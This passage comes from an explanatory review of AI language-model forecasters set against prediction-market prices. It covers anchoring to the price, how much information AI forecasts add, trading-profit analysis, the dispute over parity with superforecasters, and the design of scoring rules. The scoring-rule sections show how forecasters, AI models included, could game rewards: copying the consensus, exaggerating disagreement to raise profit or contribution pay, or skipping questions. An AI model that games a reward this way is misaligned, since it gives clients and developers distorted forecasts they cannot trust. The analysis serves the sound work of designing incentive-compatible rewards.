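| The same, with the price as a starting point | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| 70% price, 30% GPT-5.1 starting from the price | 0.139 | 0.067 |

The instruction improved both measures across 856 contracts. GPT-5.1 became better calibrated than the market, but its Brier score was still worse.

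The published scores show how far the model strayed. If a mixture gives the model a weight of w, its Brier score is

w × model's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w)D,

where D is the average squared distance between the model's forecasts and the prices. Putting in the figures for the 30% mixture gives a D of about 0.0145, so the model was typically 12 points from the price. The formula also gives the best weight for the model, which is about 0.27. Kim and colleagues' own search agrees, since weights between 20% and 40% worked about equally well.

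GPT-5.1 would therefore have done best by moving only about a quarter as far from the price as it did. In the error regression described earlier, fitted without a constant, the slope would be about +0.7. The slope expected in a winner-take-all contest between forecasters with good signals is +0.19, so GPT-5.1 exaggerated much more than those forecasters would, even though nobody was rewarding it for standing out. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models can overreact to weak or noisy clues in the text.

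The model's forecast and the price were on opposite sides of 50% for 70 contracts, and the price scored better on 42 of them. The model scored better on 22 of the 38 contracts priced between 50% and 70%, but chance could easily produce that result. It scored better on only 1 of the 14 contracts priced above 70%.

Murphy found that the way an agent keeps notes can also change how well it uses a price. In one version of Murphy's system, the agent wrote down a probability and a summary of the evidence at every step. The prompt included the price with or without these notes. Keeping them raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's index score on market questions from 78.9, which was below the price's score, to 84.2, which was above it. The typical spread between runs on the same question fell from about nine percentage points to three. Gemini 3 Flash improved by a similar amount, but GPT-5.4 didn't improve, and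 Murphy doesn't know why.

### Holding forecasts close to the analysts' average

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, tested a stronger kind of anchoring with 13 open models that forecast companies' earnings per share. The models read part of a company's quarterly report, along with financial rankings and a summary of analysts' forecasts. In the direct version, a model gave its own earnings figure. In the anchored version, it could give only an adjustment to the analysts' average, with instructions to stay near zero unless the report contained strong evidence.

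The models saw the consensus in both the direct and the anchored versions, so the experiment measures the effect of building a forecast from the consensus, not the effect of seeing it. In the direct version, only 41.1% of forecasts fell within the range of the analysts' own forecasts, even though the models had seen the analysts' average. Anchoring raised that share to 59.5%.

Wang and colleagues also report that anchoring made forecasts less accurate, raising the mean absolute error by 10.8. They don't give a unit, but if it is dollars per share, a typical company's error can't have risen that much. The prompt let the models adjust the consensus by at most 3 in either direction. If they stayed within that limit, the error could rise by 10.8 only if the consensus had a mean absolute error at least 7.8 higher than the direct forecasts did. A few extreme cases, or figures recorded on different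 scales, probably account for much of the increase.

Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to extreme cases, and they show less harm from anchoring. Anchoring hardly changed how often a model had a smaller error than the median analyst, but it made models 7.4 percentage points less likely to beat the best analyst on a given company. But the best analyst is often someone whose forecast was far from the average and turned out to be right, so a forecaster who stays near the average will rarely beat that person, even with an honest forecast.

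The models differed more from one another, on average, when they were anchored to the consensus. In the direct version, each model's forecasts fell on average between the 37th and 49th percentile of the analysts' forecasts. In the anchored version, these averages ranged from the 30th to the 75th percentile. The models all started from the same number, but some usually adjusted it upward and others downward.

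Of these experiments, only the earnings study both pushed models toward the consensus and reported worse accuracy, and its error figures are hard to trust. In the mention-market study and ForecastBench's paired runs, the models lost accuracy by moving too far from the price.

### Anchoring in the prompt or a habit from training

ForecastBench runs the same model with and without the price in its prompt, which isolates the effect of including the price but doesn't show why the model responds as it does. Bastani and colleagues wrote that language models had "discovered a shortcut", but a model can repeat a number from its prompt even if nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

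People's estimates often drift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a way to separate this from sensible use of information. The researchers show a model a high or a low number and ask it to estimate a quantity. They then calculate

(ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high number − ln low number).

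The result is 0 if the model ignores the number and 1 if its estimates move in full proportion to it. The researchers calculate this once with numbers they present as irrelevant and once with numbers they present as informative. The same comparison would work for market prices. If a model moves just as far toward 30% whether the prompt labels it a random number or a market price, the model isn't treating the price as evidence.

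Another test in the study changes the base rate and keeps the evidence fixed. For the budget bill, this would mean showing a model different prices with the same room booking, which it knows traders have missed. At prices of 10%, 30% and 50%, a model that combined the price and the booking correctly would answer 15%, 40% and 61%. A model that copied the price would answer 10%, 30% and 50%, and one that ignored the price and started from even odds would answer 61% each time. How the answers change with the price shows whether the model uses the price, and how far they are from it shows whether the model uses the booking.

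These tests measure a model's behavior at one point in time, so a researcher would have to run them before and after training to see whether training changed it. Afifi and colleagues come closest to doing this. Hiding the price worsened their small model's score by about 0.04 both before and after training, which gives no sign that training on outcomes made it more dependent on the price. But the model never saw the price during training, so it had no chance to learn to copy it.

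Training with the price visible might instead teach a model to copy the price long before it learns to use its own evidence, even though the scoring rule favours the honest forecast. ForecastBench's baseline models lose 0.017 per question by straying from the price, so a model like these can improve its score quickly just by straying less. Once it copies the price, it has much less to gain from learning when to disagree. On the budget bill, that gain is only 0.01, which the luck of a single outcome easily hides.

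None of these studies tests that possibility directly. The controlled experiment with budget bills proposed earlier could test it by showing the same price and booking to the copies trained with prices visible and the copies trained with prices hidden. If the copies trained with visible prices gave the booking less weight than the others did, and less than it deserved, training would have caused the difference.

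## Whether AI forecasts add information to the consensus

Most of the AI forecasters described so far were less accurate than the market price. Their forecasts can still be useful to someone who already has the price, because they can reflect information that traders missed.

### Less accurate but still useful

Suppose a system forecasts the 1,000 budget bills without access to the market price of 30%. It checks whether each bill has a room booking, but it starts from even odds, so it forecasts 61% for bills with a booking and 35% for bills without one. Both forecasts are too high. Its average Brier score is 0.235, compared with 0.210 for the price, so a client who could use only one of them should use the price.

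A client who can use both will do better. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the best mixture. For each question, let d be the forecast minus the price and e the price minus the outcome. The best weight on the forecast is

−(average of d × e) / (average of d²),

and the mixture improves on the price's Brier score by

(average of d × e)² / (average of d²).

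The weight is positive if the price tends to be too low when the forecast is above it and too high when the forecast is below it. For the bills, the best weight for the system is 26%, and the mixture scores about 0.0035 better than the price alone.

Another measure is the gain in log-likelihood from adding the AI's forecast to a regression that predicts outcomes from the price. This gain is the improvement in the logarithmic score, measured in nats when the score uses natural logarithms. In the bill example, the regression uses past outcomes to adjust this system's 61% forecasts to 40% and its 35% forecasts to 19%. The average logarithmic score falls from 0.611 to 0.584, a gain of 0.027 nats per bill.

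| Forecast | Bills with a booking | Bills without | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| AI system | 61% | 35% | 0.235 |
| Mixture, 26% AI system | 38% | 31% | 0.206 |
| Regression on price and AI system | 40% | 19% | 0.199 |

A client can use the weight to judge how far to trust the system's numbers as they stand. The log-likelihood gain measures how much the system's evidence adds to the price, even if its forecasts express that evidence badly. A forecaster that copies the price has a gain of zero, but one that shades its forecasts halfway toward the price on every bill still gets the full 0.027 nats, because the regression can undo the shading.

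### Close to zero on ForecastBench

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) is the largest measurement of this gain, using 370,972 forecasts on ForecastBench market questions from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. On average, a model added 0.0012 nats of information beyond the market price, less than a twentieth of what the room booking adds in the budget example. Newer models did no better than older ones, although the 2026 rounds have only about 40 to 100 resolved questions each.

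Adding a variable to a regression slightly improves its fit to its own data, even if the variable is useless. With N questions, the expected gain from a useless variable is 1/(2N) nats, or 0.002 nats for 250 questions. Vaticinus subtracted this amount, which removed about three quarters of the models' apparent gain.

A result near zero could also mean that nobody can add much to these prices. To check, Vaticinus ran the same calculation on 23 superforecasters from July 2024, the only round with published human forecasts. They added about 0.09 nats each. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the superforecasters' lead over the models was 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the lead is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

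Some of the superforecasters' gain over the market price may also come from news that traders had by the time forecasts were due. Vaticinus appears to have compared all forecasters with the price in the prompts, which was ten days old by then, and superforecasters could follow the news during those ten days. The older price had a Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions. Dominus reports a Brier score of 0.100 for the due-date price on almost the same questions. The superforecasters still beat this newer price, with a score of 0.083.

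The models had little access to information that traders lacked. ForecastBench ran them from fixed prompts, only some of which included news articles. Outside teams also entered systems with research tools, which added 0.0040 nats on average, but this fell to about zero when Vaticinus left out their best round. The study therefore provides strong evidence about models that answer from memory, but little about systems that do research.

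Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, and a finding that ordinary models add nothing makes specialised systems look more valuable. But it used public data and published its code, so others can check the result.

Dominus instead compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entrants with that of the due-date price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast looked significantly better. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entrants that weren't clearly worse than the price.

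Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who are the benchmark's human reference, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was leading the same leaderboard.

A significantly worse score doesn't show that an entrant had nothing to add. The system in the table above would also fail this test, given enough bills. The test also disadvantages entrants that relied on the older price in their prompts, because the due-date price scored better by about 0.008. When Dominus used the older price as the standard, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than a copier would, and the rest, about a quarter, scored better.

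### Mixing AI forecasts with prices

The evidence that AI forecasts add information is clearer for systems that do their own research. The investment firm Bridgewater tested its *AIA Forecaster* on 322 questions from busy prediction markets, with five forecast dates for each. The system scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a mixture with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than either. The weights for each mixed forecast were fitted without using that forecast's outcome. By the mixture formula given earlier, these scores imply that the system's forecasts were typically about 21 percentage points from the market price.

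The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 12% to 47%. It is probably too narrow, because five forecasts on one question share the same outcome. The test also used past events, so searches could have turned up articles that gave away the outcome. Bridgewater estimates that about 1.65% of its search results leaked information this way. Removing every flagged result barely changed the system's score on ForecastBench, but Bridgewater reports no similar comparison for the mixture.

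On ForecastBench's market questions, the same method gave the system 87% of the weight. But that version had been given the market price, so its forecasts already included much of the information in that price.

Tiwari and colleagues found a smaller benefit with much weaker forecasters. They tested four open models from OpenAI and Meta, without search or news, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, once these had been corrected for any miscalibration. Adding all four models' forecasts to the existing ones still improved the score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732.

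It is surprising that models given no news could improve on a market. They might recognise types of question that crowds tend to misjudge. Some of the outcomes might also have been in their training data, which the researchers tried to exclude but couldn't rule out. On 1,173 later questions the improvement was about the same size, but its confidence interval included zero.

The benefit was much smaller when more people had contributed to the existing forecast. When the researchers sorted the market and crowd questions into four groups by participation, the models' combined weight was 20% in the group with the least participation and 3% in the group with the most. The mixture improved the Brier score by 0.0037 on Manifold and by 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

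Dividing a small Brier gain by twice the price's own Brier score converts it roughly to nats. By this conversion, Tiwari and colleagues found a gain of about 0.02 nats on market and crowd questions, more than ten times Vaticinus's average. Differences in method could explain much of the gap. Vaticinus tested one model at a time and fitted a single regression to all the platforms in a round, so a gain in thinly traded markets could be masked by results from busy ones. Tiwari and colleagues combined four models and let the weights vary by platform.

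They also found that the models contributed only about half as much if they saw the existing forecast before answering. We would expect this if seeing a consensus led models to leave some of their own information out of their forecasts. Vaticinus found no drop when the prompt included the price, but its models contributed almost nothing even without the price, so there was little room for one.

### Large disagreements with the market

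A client with a market price and an AI forecast most needs to know what to do when the two are far apart. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models to forecast 150 Kalshi markets on five dates, from just after each market opened to just before it closed. The models could search the web but couldn't see the market price.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Its Brier score was 17% better than the market price's on the first date and 83% worse on the last. Three other models also beat the price on the first date, but none did on the last. The researchers suggest that early prices reflect few trades and leave out public information that a search can find.

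Claude was more than 20 points from the price in 303 of its 750 forecasts. Its success in those cases depended on how sure the market was:

| Market price | Large disagreements | Claude beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 68 | 81% |
| 10 to 20 points from 50% | 52 | 65% |
| More than 40 points from 50% | 81 | 20% |

Claude's result in the last row is better than it looks. If beating the market means having the smaller error, Claude could do so on these questions only when the unlikely outcome happened. Market prices implied that this would happen less than 10% of the time, but it happened about 20% of the time. Claude's disagreement was therefore a sign that the market was too confident, and a client could have used it by moving a little toward Claude's forecast. Claude's own forecasts were much too far from the market price, and their Brier score in these cases was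 72% worse than the market's.

These percentages have no confidence intervals, and many of the cases are repeated forecasts on the same market. Leaked news from after the forecast date could also have produced part of the pattern, because knowing the outcome helps most when the market forecast is uncertain. The researchers limited searches to articles from before that date, but Bridgewater's checks show that such limits don't always work.

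### Profit without accuracy

Turtel and colleagues' simulated trades, described earlier, made money with forecasts that were less accurate than the market. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a trader with a forecast p buys 2(p − q) contracts at a price of q, or bets against the event if the result is negative. For a yes-or-no question, the expected profit is

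(price's Brier score − forecast's Brier score) + (p − q)² − trading losses.

The first term is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy, which may be negative. The second grows with the distance between the forecast and the price. The third accounts for the cost of pushing the price up by buying.

For a budget bill with a room booking, the system described above forecasts 61% when the price is 30%. The trader buys 0.62 contracts at 30 cents each. Such contracts are worth 40 cents each on average, so the trader makes about 6 cents on average. The forecast's expected Brier score is 0.034 worse than the price's, but the trade is still profitable because the squared distance between the forecast and the price is larger, at 0.095. The trader loses a little on the other bills and makes about 2.7 cents per bill overall, before costs.

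Averaged over many questions, the strategy's profit before costs is −2 × (average of d × e), in the notation used for mixtures. This is positive exactly when the best mixture of the forecaster and the price gives the forecaster a positive weight. A trading profit, if it isn't luck, is therefore evidence that the forecaster adds information to the price, not that it is more accurate than the price.

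Gu and colleagues applied the strategy to 94,453 past forecasts by 18 models. Three of the top performers had significantly better Brier scores than the market: Gemini 3.1 Pro with one of its prompts, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their simulated returns were between 27% and 39%. One version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the market but still returned 17%, while most of the models lost money.

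The three winners are some of the strongest evidence that an AI forecaster can beat a market price, but for two of them the confidence interval for the advantage barely excludes zero. The intervals also don't account for the researchers having selected the best performers, and the simulation assumes that trading doesn't move prices. In a live test, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, but excluding its three best and three worst trades lowers the return from 80% to 24%. One of the researchers works at Kalshi, which earns fees when people trade.

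### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are the clearest case of people whose forecasts add information to market prices, so an AI system that matched them would probably add some too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had probably matched them on ForecastBench. Cassi's system ranked highest and was the first from a named team to outperform the superforecasters on market questions.

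The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, because a test with few questions can also produce high p-values when there is a real difference. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and only 57 of that round's market questions have resolved.

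The leading AI systems are too new to have answered those questions alongside the superforecasters, so the benchmark compares the two groups by how far each beats the market price on its own questions. This comparison is fair only if the price was equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026. If prices have become more accurate, the comparison puts the newer AI systems at a disadvantage.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared improving AI systems with one old set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and teams have outperformed individuals in earlier research. Good Judgment also said that nobody had checked whether the top systems were copying market prices. It cited a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market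 and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and it cites its own client work as evidence. The institute had acknowledged that its human data were old. The complaint about copying is weaker in Cassi's case. Dominus calculates that copying the price in the prompts would earn 71 points on the Brier Index, and copying the due-date price would earn 72. Cassi's system scored 76.6, which copying alone can't explain, although luck might.

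The published index adds to the confusion because it can fall even when a forecaster's margin over the market stays the same. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market in Brier points hadn't changed. It fell because the leaderboard adds back the average difficulty of all its questions, and newer questions were harder.

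Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's results as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but no longer is. According to Wilson, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

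The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who has been working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says they are now close. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, though that claim rests partly on the institute's July post.

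The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

### Agreement among AI models

As more people use AI forecasts, the average of several models becomes a consensus of its own. A new model adds little to that average if it makes the same mistakes as the others.

Suppose five models are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Their average is still typically off by 9.6 points, by the formula given earlier for a crowd. Adding one more model with the same accuracy but independent errors, and giving it half the total weight, would reduce the typical error to 6.9 points.

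Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for this effect on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among four leading models and one they had trained for forecasting. The best combination used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

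They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% score 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Removing the trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 ranked only third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models, so that ranking understated its usefulness to the team.

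The differences are small for a sample of 113 questions, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They work at Mantic, which builds forecasting systems and has an interest in showing that a specially trained model is worth adding. Mantic also gave all the models research it had collected in advance, which probably made their forecasts more alike than if each model had run its own search.

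Aitchison and colleagues trained their model on forecasting questions with reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy. Its forecasts were further from Gemini's than those of GPT-5 or Kimi K2.5 were. Such training evidently doesn't have to make a model agree with other AI models. The study doesn't report how the model forecast before training, though, so the difference may have been there from the start.

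A model can also differ from other models and still be close to the market. In Lee and colleagues' data, Grok 4.1-fast, a later relative of the Grok that stood out in Mantic's team, had the errors most like the market's.

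## Scoring rules and procedures that remove the pull

A developer who wants forecasts that add something to the market price can change how a forecaster is rewarded for agreeing with it. The budget bill, where the price is 30% and the forecaster believes 40%, is a simple case for comparing the options. A good design gives the forecaster its highest expected score for reporting 40%, no reward for copying 30%, and enough reward for the difference to make the research worthwhile.

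Under the plain Brier score, reporting 40% gives the best expected score. But the copier expects 0.25 and the honest forecaster 0.24, so copying without doing any work scores almost as well.

### Subtracting the price's score

The simplest change is to pay the forecaster the price's Brier score minus its own. Write c for the price, p for the forecaster's belief and q for its report. The price's expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), and the forecaster's is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

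(c − p)² − (q − p)².

The report doesn't affect the first term, so the best report is still p. Copying scores zero whatever happens to the bill. An honest report scores 0.01 on average, and reports of 35% and 45% each average 0.0075.

Subtracting the price's Brier score doesn't change the ranking either if every forecaster answers the same questions. Each forecaster's average reward is the price's average Brier score minus its own, and the price's average is the same for everyone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* gives this proof and checks it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where the two rankings were identical in all 25. The subtraction also doesn't change training with GRPO, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same question, so the subtracted amount cancels.

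Subtracting the market price's score from each forecaster's score can change the ranking when forecasters answer different questions, because those who chose easy ones lose their advantage. When they all answer the same questions, subtraction shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, but readers can still see at once whether a system has beaten the price.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a benchmark that scores AI agents on Polymarket questions this way. They calculate that an agent with a true advantage of 0.02 over the price needs about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of detection, and that an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. On the budget bills, where the advantage is 0.01, an 80% chance of detection takes about 750 independent bills. This is fewer than their figure for the same advantage because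 rewards vary less when forecasts stay within ten points of the price. The 380 bills calculated earlier would give only about an even chance of detection.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also split the reward into a gain from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones and a loss from poor calibration. The system that forecast the budget bills without seeing the price gains 0.011 from checking the bookings and loses 0.036 because its probabilities are too high. Its reward is therefore −0.025, though its forecasts are useful in a mixture.

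### Ways to get the subtraction wrong

Some scorers divide by the price's score to get a percentage improvement. *Forecasting* lists this "skill score" among the improper rules still in common use. On a single budget bill, the divisor is 0.49 if the bill passes and 0.09 if it fails, so the forecaster's error counts more than five times as much when the bill fails. The report with the best expected score therefore drops to 11%, even though the forecaster thinks the price is too low. Dividing average scores over hundreds of questions does much less harm, because one outcome barely changes the divisor.

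A platform can also subtract the average of all members' scores from each member's score. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this rewards people for copying the crowd. Suppose two members put a bill's chance of passing at 10% and 50%, for an average of 30%. If the bill passes, their Brier scores (where lower is better) average 0.53, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it fails, their scores average 0.13, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. A member who copies the average forecast therefore gains 0.04 either way. A member who researches the question and forecasts honestly gains 0.05 on average, so copying the crowd on 100 such questions gains as much as researching 80 of them.

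Metaculus's points system in 2021 had a similar weakness. One of the two researchers, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new member could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median. Copying also slows the crowd's response to news, because people who copy on many questions rarely return to update their forecasts.

Rewarding the average gain per question also encourages forecasters to skip questions on which they expect a smaller gain than usual. A forecaster who usually beats the price by 0.02 should skip the budget bill, because an expected gain of 0.01 would lower the average. Rewarding the total gain removes this incentive. ForecastBench's original design instead required language models to answer every question. Karger and colleagues explain that it filled any missing forecast on a market question with the crowd's forecast, which would earn zero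 under a reward measured relative to the crowd.

Subtracting the crowd's score also can't fix a scoring rule that was improper to begin with. Good Judgment Open averaged Brier scores over the time a question was open, which gave the early days far more weight if the question resolved early. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that. The question stays open for a year if the event doesn't happen. During those two weeks, a forecast of 74% gets the best expected score, with or without subtracting the crowd's score.

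Subtracting the price's score pulls people who dislike risk toward the consensus, because copying the price becomes the safe report. Under the plain Brier score, the safe report was 50%. Suppose a client pays $100 times the reward. On the budget bill, an honest report gains $13 if the bill passes and loses $7 if it fails, while copying the price gains and loses nothing. Someone with only $50, who values money by its logarithm, would do best to report about 35%. A training algorithm that maximises average reward doesn't have this problem.

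### Paying forecasters to move the price

The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule turns the same idea into a market. It starts with a public forecast, which anyone can replace with their own. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the logarithmic score of their forecast minus that of the forecast they replaced, where higher scores are better. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, Waggoner (2017) treats scoring rules and markets as answers to the same question of how to get one person or a group to make an accurate prediction.

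A forecaster who moves the budget bill from 30% to 40% gains ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288 nats, if it passes and loses 0.154 if it fails. The average is

0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 ≈ 0.023 nats.

Under the market rule, a forecaster that leaves the price at 30% scores zero. Reporting honestly instead gains it 0.023 nats, the same as under the ordinary logarithmic score, because it can't change the score of the forecast it replaces. The market rule therefore doesn't strengthen the incentive to be honest.

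Once the public forecast is 40%, the next participant has to know something else to expect a profit. Each person is therefore paid only for information that earlier participants hadn't supplied. The sponsor's cost is also limited, because the payments add up to the last forecast's score minus the first's. If the market opens at 30%, the sponsor pays at most 1.20 nats if the bill passes and 0.36 if it fails, however many people take part.

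The argument for honesty assumes that each person acts once. Someone who expects another turn might mislead the others first and profit by correcting them later. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 case from PredictIt, an ordinary betting market. An unknown polling group published a survey that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. The next day, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. A political scientist who looked into it suspected that the pollsters mainly wanted to fool the press, but may also have wanted to move the market.

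### Rewards that overshoot

Betting profit rewards useful disagreement with the market price, but it gives a model no reason to learn how far to disagree. Suppose a developer pays a model the profit from one contract, bought if its forecast is above the price and sold if it is below. On the budget bill, any forecast above 30% buys a contract for 30 cents that is worth 40 cents on average. A forecast of 31% earns the same average profit of 10 cents as a forecast of 40% or 99%, and copying the price earns nothing.

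Letting the stake grow with the disagreement makes things worse if the price stays fixed, because the model can then raise its expected profit by exaggerating. For example, a $1 contract might have a price c of 30 cents when the model believes the probability p is 40%. If the model reports a probability q and buys 2(q − c) contracts, its expected profit is 2(q − c)(p − c), which keeps rising with q. It expects to earn 2 cents by reporting 40% and 14 cents by reporting 100%.

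The problem disappears if buying pushes up the price, as it does under Hanson's rule. Suppose the model pushes the price from 30 cents to 40. It buys 0.2 contracts at an average of 35 cents and makes 5 cents on each, for a total of 1 cent. If it pushes the price to one dollar instead, it buys 1.4 contracts at an average of 65 cents and loses 35 cents. In both cases, the profit or loss equals the model's Brier reward minus the price's score.

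Profits in real markets also depend on how and where a forecaster trades. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day test in which six leading language models traded with real money. Each model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%.

If a client plans to average each forecast with the price and rewards the accuracy of that average, forecasters will also exaggerate. When the price is 30%, a forecaster who believes 40% has to report 50% to bring the average to 40%. An honest report produces an average of 35%, which beats the price by 0.0075, while the exaggerated one beats it by 0.01. If the forecast gets a weight of w, the best report is c + (p − c)/w, where c is the price and p is the honest forecast. With a weight of one third, that is 60%. The exaggeration makes the client's average more accurate but misleads anyone who reads the forecast alone.

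The client could instead re-estimate the weight from past results. If a forecaster always doubles its distance from the price, the estimated weight halves and the mixture stays the same, so the forecaster has no reason to start or stop exaggerating. Used as a reward, the log-likelihood gain described earlier has the same weakness. It is also too noisy to rank individual systems. Vaticinus split the questions in each ForecastBench round at random and compared the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 for the Brier score and 0.09 for the gain.

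Contribution weighting, which David Budescu and Eva Chen published in 2015, measures how much each member improves a crowd's forecasts by comparing the score of the crowd's average on each past question with and without that member. Future forecasts give more weight to members who helped on average and no weight to the rest. Suppose nine members say 30% on the budget bill and a tenth says 40%. The tenth member raises the average to 31%, which improves its expected Brier score by 0.0019 if the true probability is 40%. A member who always repeats the others' average never changes the score and so gets no weight.

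This is a sensible way to combine existing forecasts but a poor way to decide what to pay for them. If payment depended on contribution, the tenth member would do best to report 100%. Even that report would raise the average only to 37%, still short of 40%, and it would improve the crowd's score by 0.0091, nearly five times as much as the honest report.

### Choosing a winner by lottery

A contest that rewards only the best score has a different problem, since forecasters may distort their reports to finish first. Witkowski and colleagues solve it with a lottery they call ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. With n forecasters, each wins the prize with probability

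1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The score here is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to one. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score.

Take the earlier contest between forecasters who believe an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, their chances of winning are:

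| Outcome | Forecaster reporting 80% | Forecaster reporting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Event doesn't happen | 58.5% | 41.5% |

Given its own beliefs, the first forecaster has a 0.8 × 48.5% + 0.2 × 58.5% = 50.5% chance of winning. Reporting 91%, which raised its chance from 20% to 80% in the ordinary contest, lowers it to 49.9% here.

ELF keeps forecasters honest by choosing the winner almost at random. On the budget bill, an honest forecaster beats a copier 50.5% of the time. Adding more bills doesn't improve those odds, because ELF averages the winning chances across questions. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so in a tournament with 274 bots even a perfect forecaster would win less than 1% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no contest that rewards honesty can more reliably pick the better of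 two forecasters on a single event. They also show that such contests can't rank forecasters by the logarithmic score, because its losses have no upper limit.

The lottery doesn't protect a developer from systems whose forecasts are unintentionally risky. In the earlier election example, one careful system competed with 20 that each assumed one candidate would win. An ordinary ranking never chose the careful system, and ELF would choose it about 5% of the time, little more than its share of the entrants.

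A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this takes a very large number of questions when the differences between forecasters are small. The honest forecaster beats the copier 54% of the time after 100 bills and 84% of the time after 10,000. Comparing their average scores directly picks the honest forecaster 82% of the time after 100 bills.

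I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are unrelated, which rules out many questions about the same election. Most developers would probably find either lottery too wasteful for choosing a product. A lottery makes more sense for a prize contest where the organiser cares more about getting honest forecasts than about who wins.

### Hiding the price

A developer can prevent a model from directly copying the market price by withholding it. Afifi and colleagues did this in training and testing, and also blocked prediction-market sites and known copies of them. Hiding a price from a model with wide knowledge is harder, because the model may have learned the crowd's view from prediction-market pages in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a Manifold question about AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad,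 where people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023.

Hiding the price also changes the honest forecast, to 61% for a system that starts from even odds and finds the room booking. The client then has to combine that forecast with the price. If traders don't know about the booking, the client can multiply the two odds. The forecast of 61% is odds of about 1.56 to 1 and the price of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, so the product is about 2 to 3, or 40%. This method fails if the system started from a different probability or used evidence that traders also had.

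Asking for a forecast both before and after showing the price keeps more information. If a system answers 61% and then moves all the way to the market's 30%, it may have decided that traders knew about the booking, or it may have abandoned its own evidence. The developer can tell which by repeating the test on bills where the system knows that traders missed the booking.

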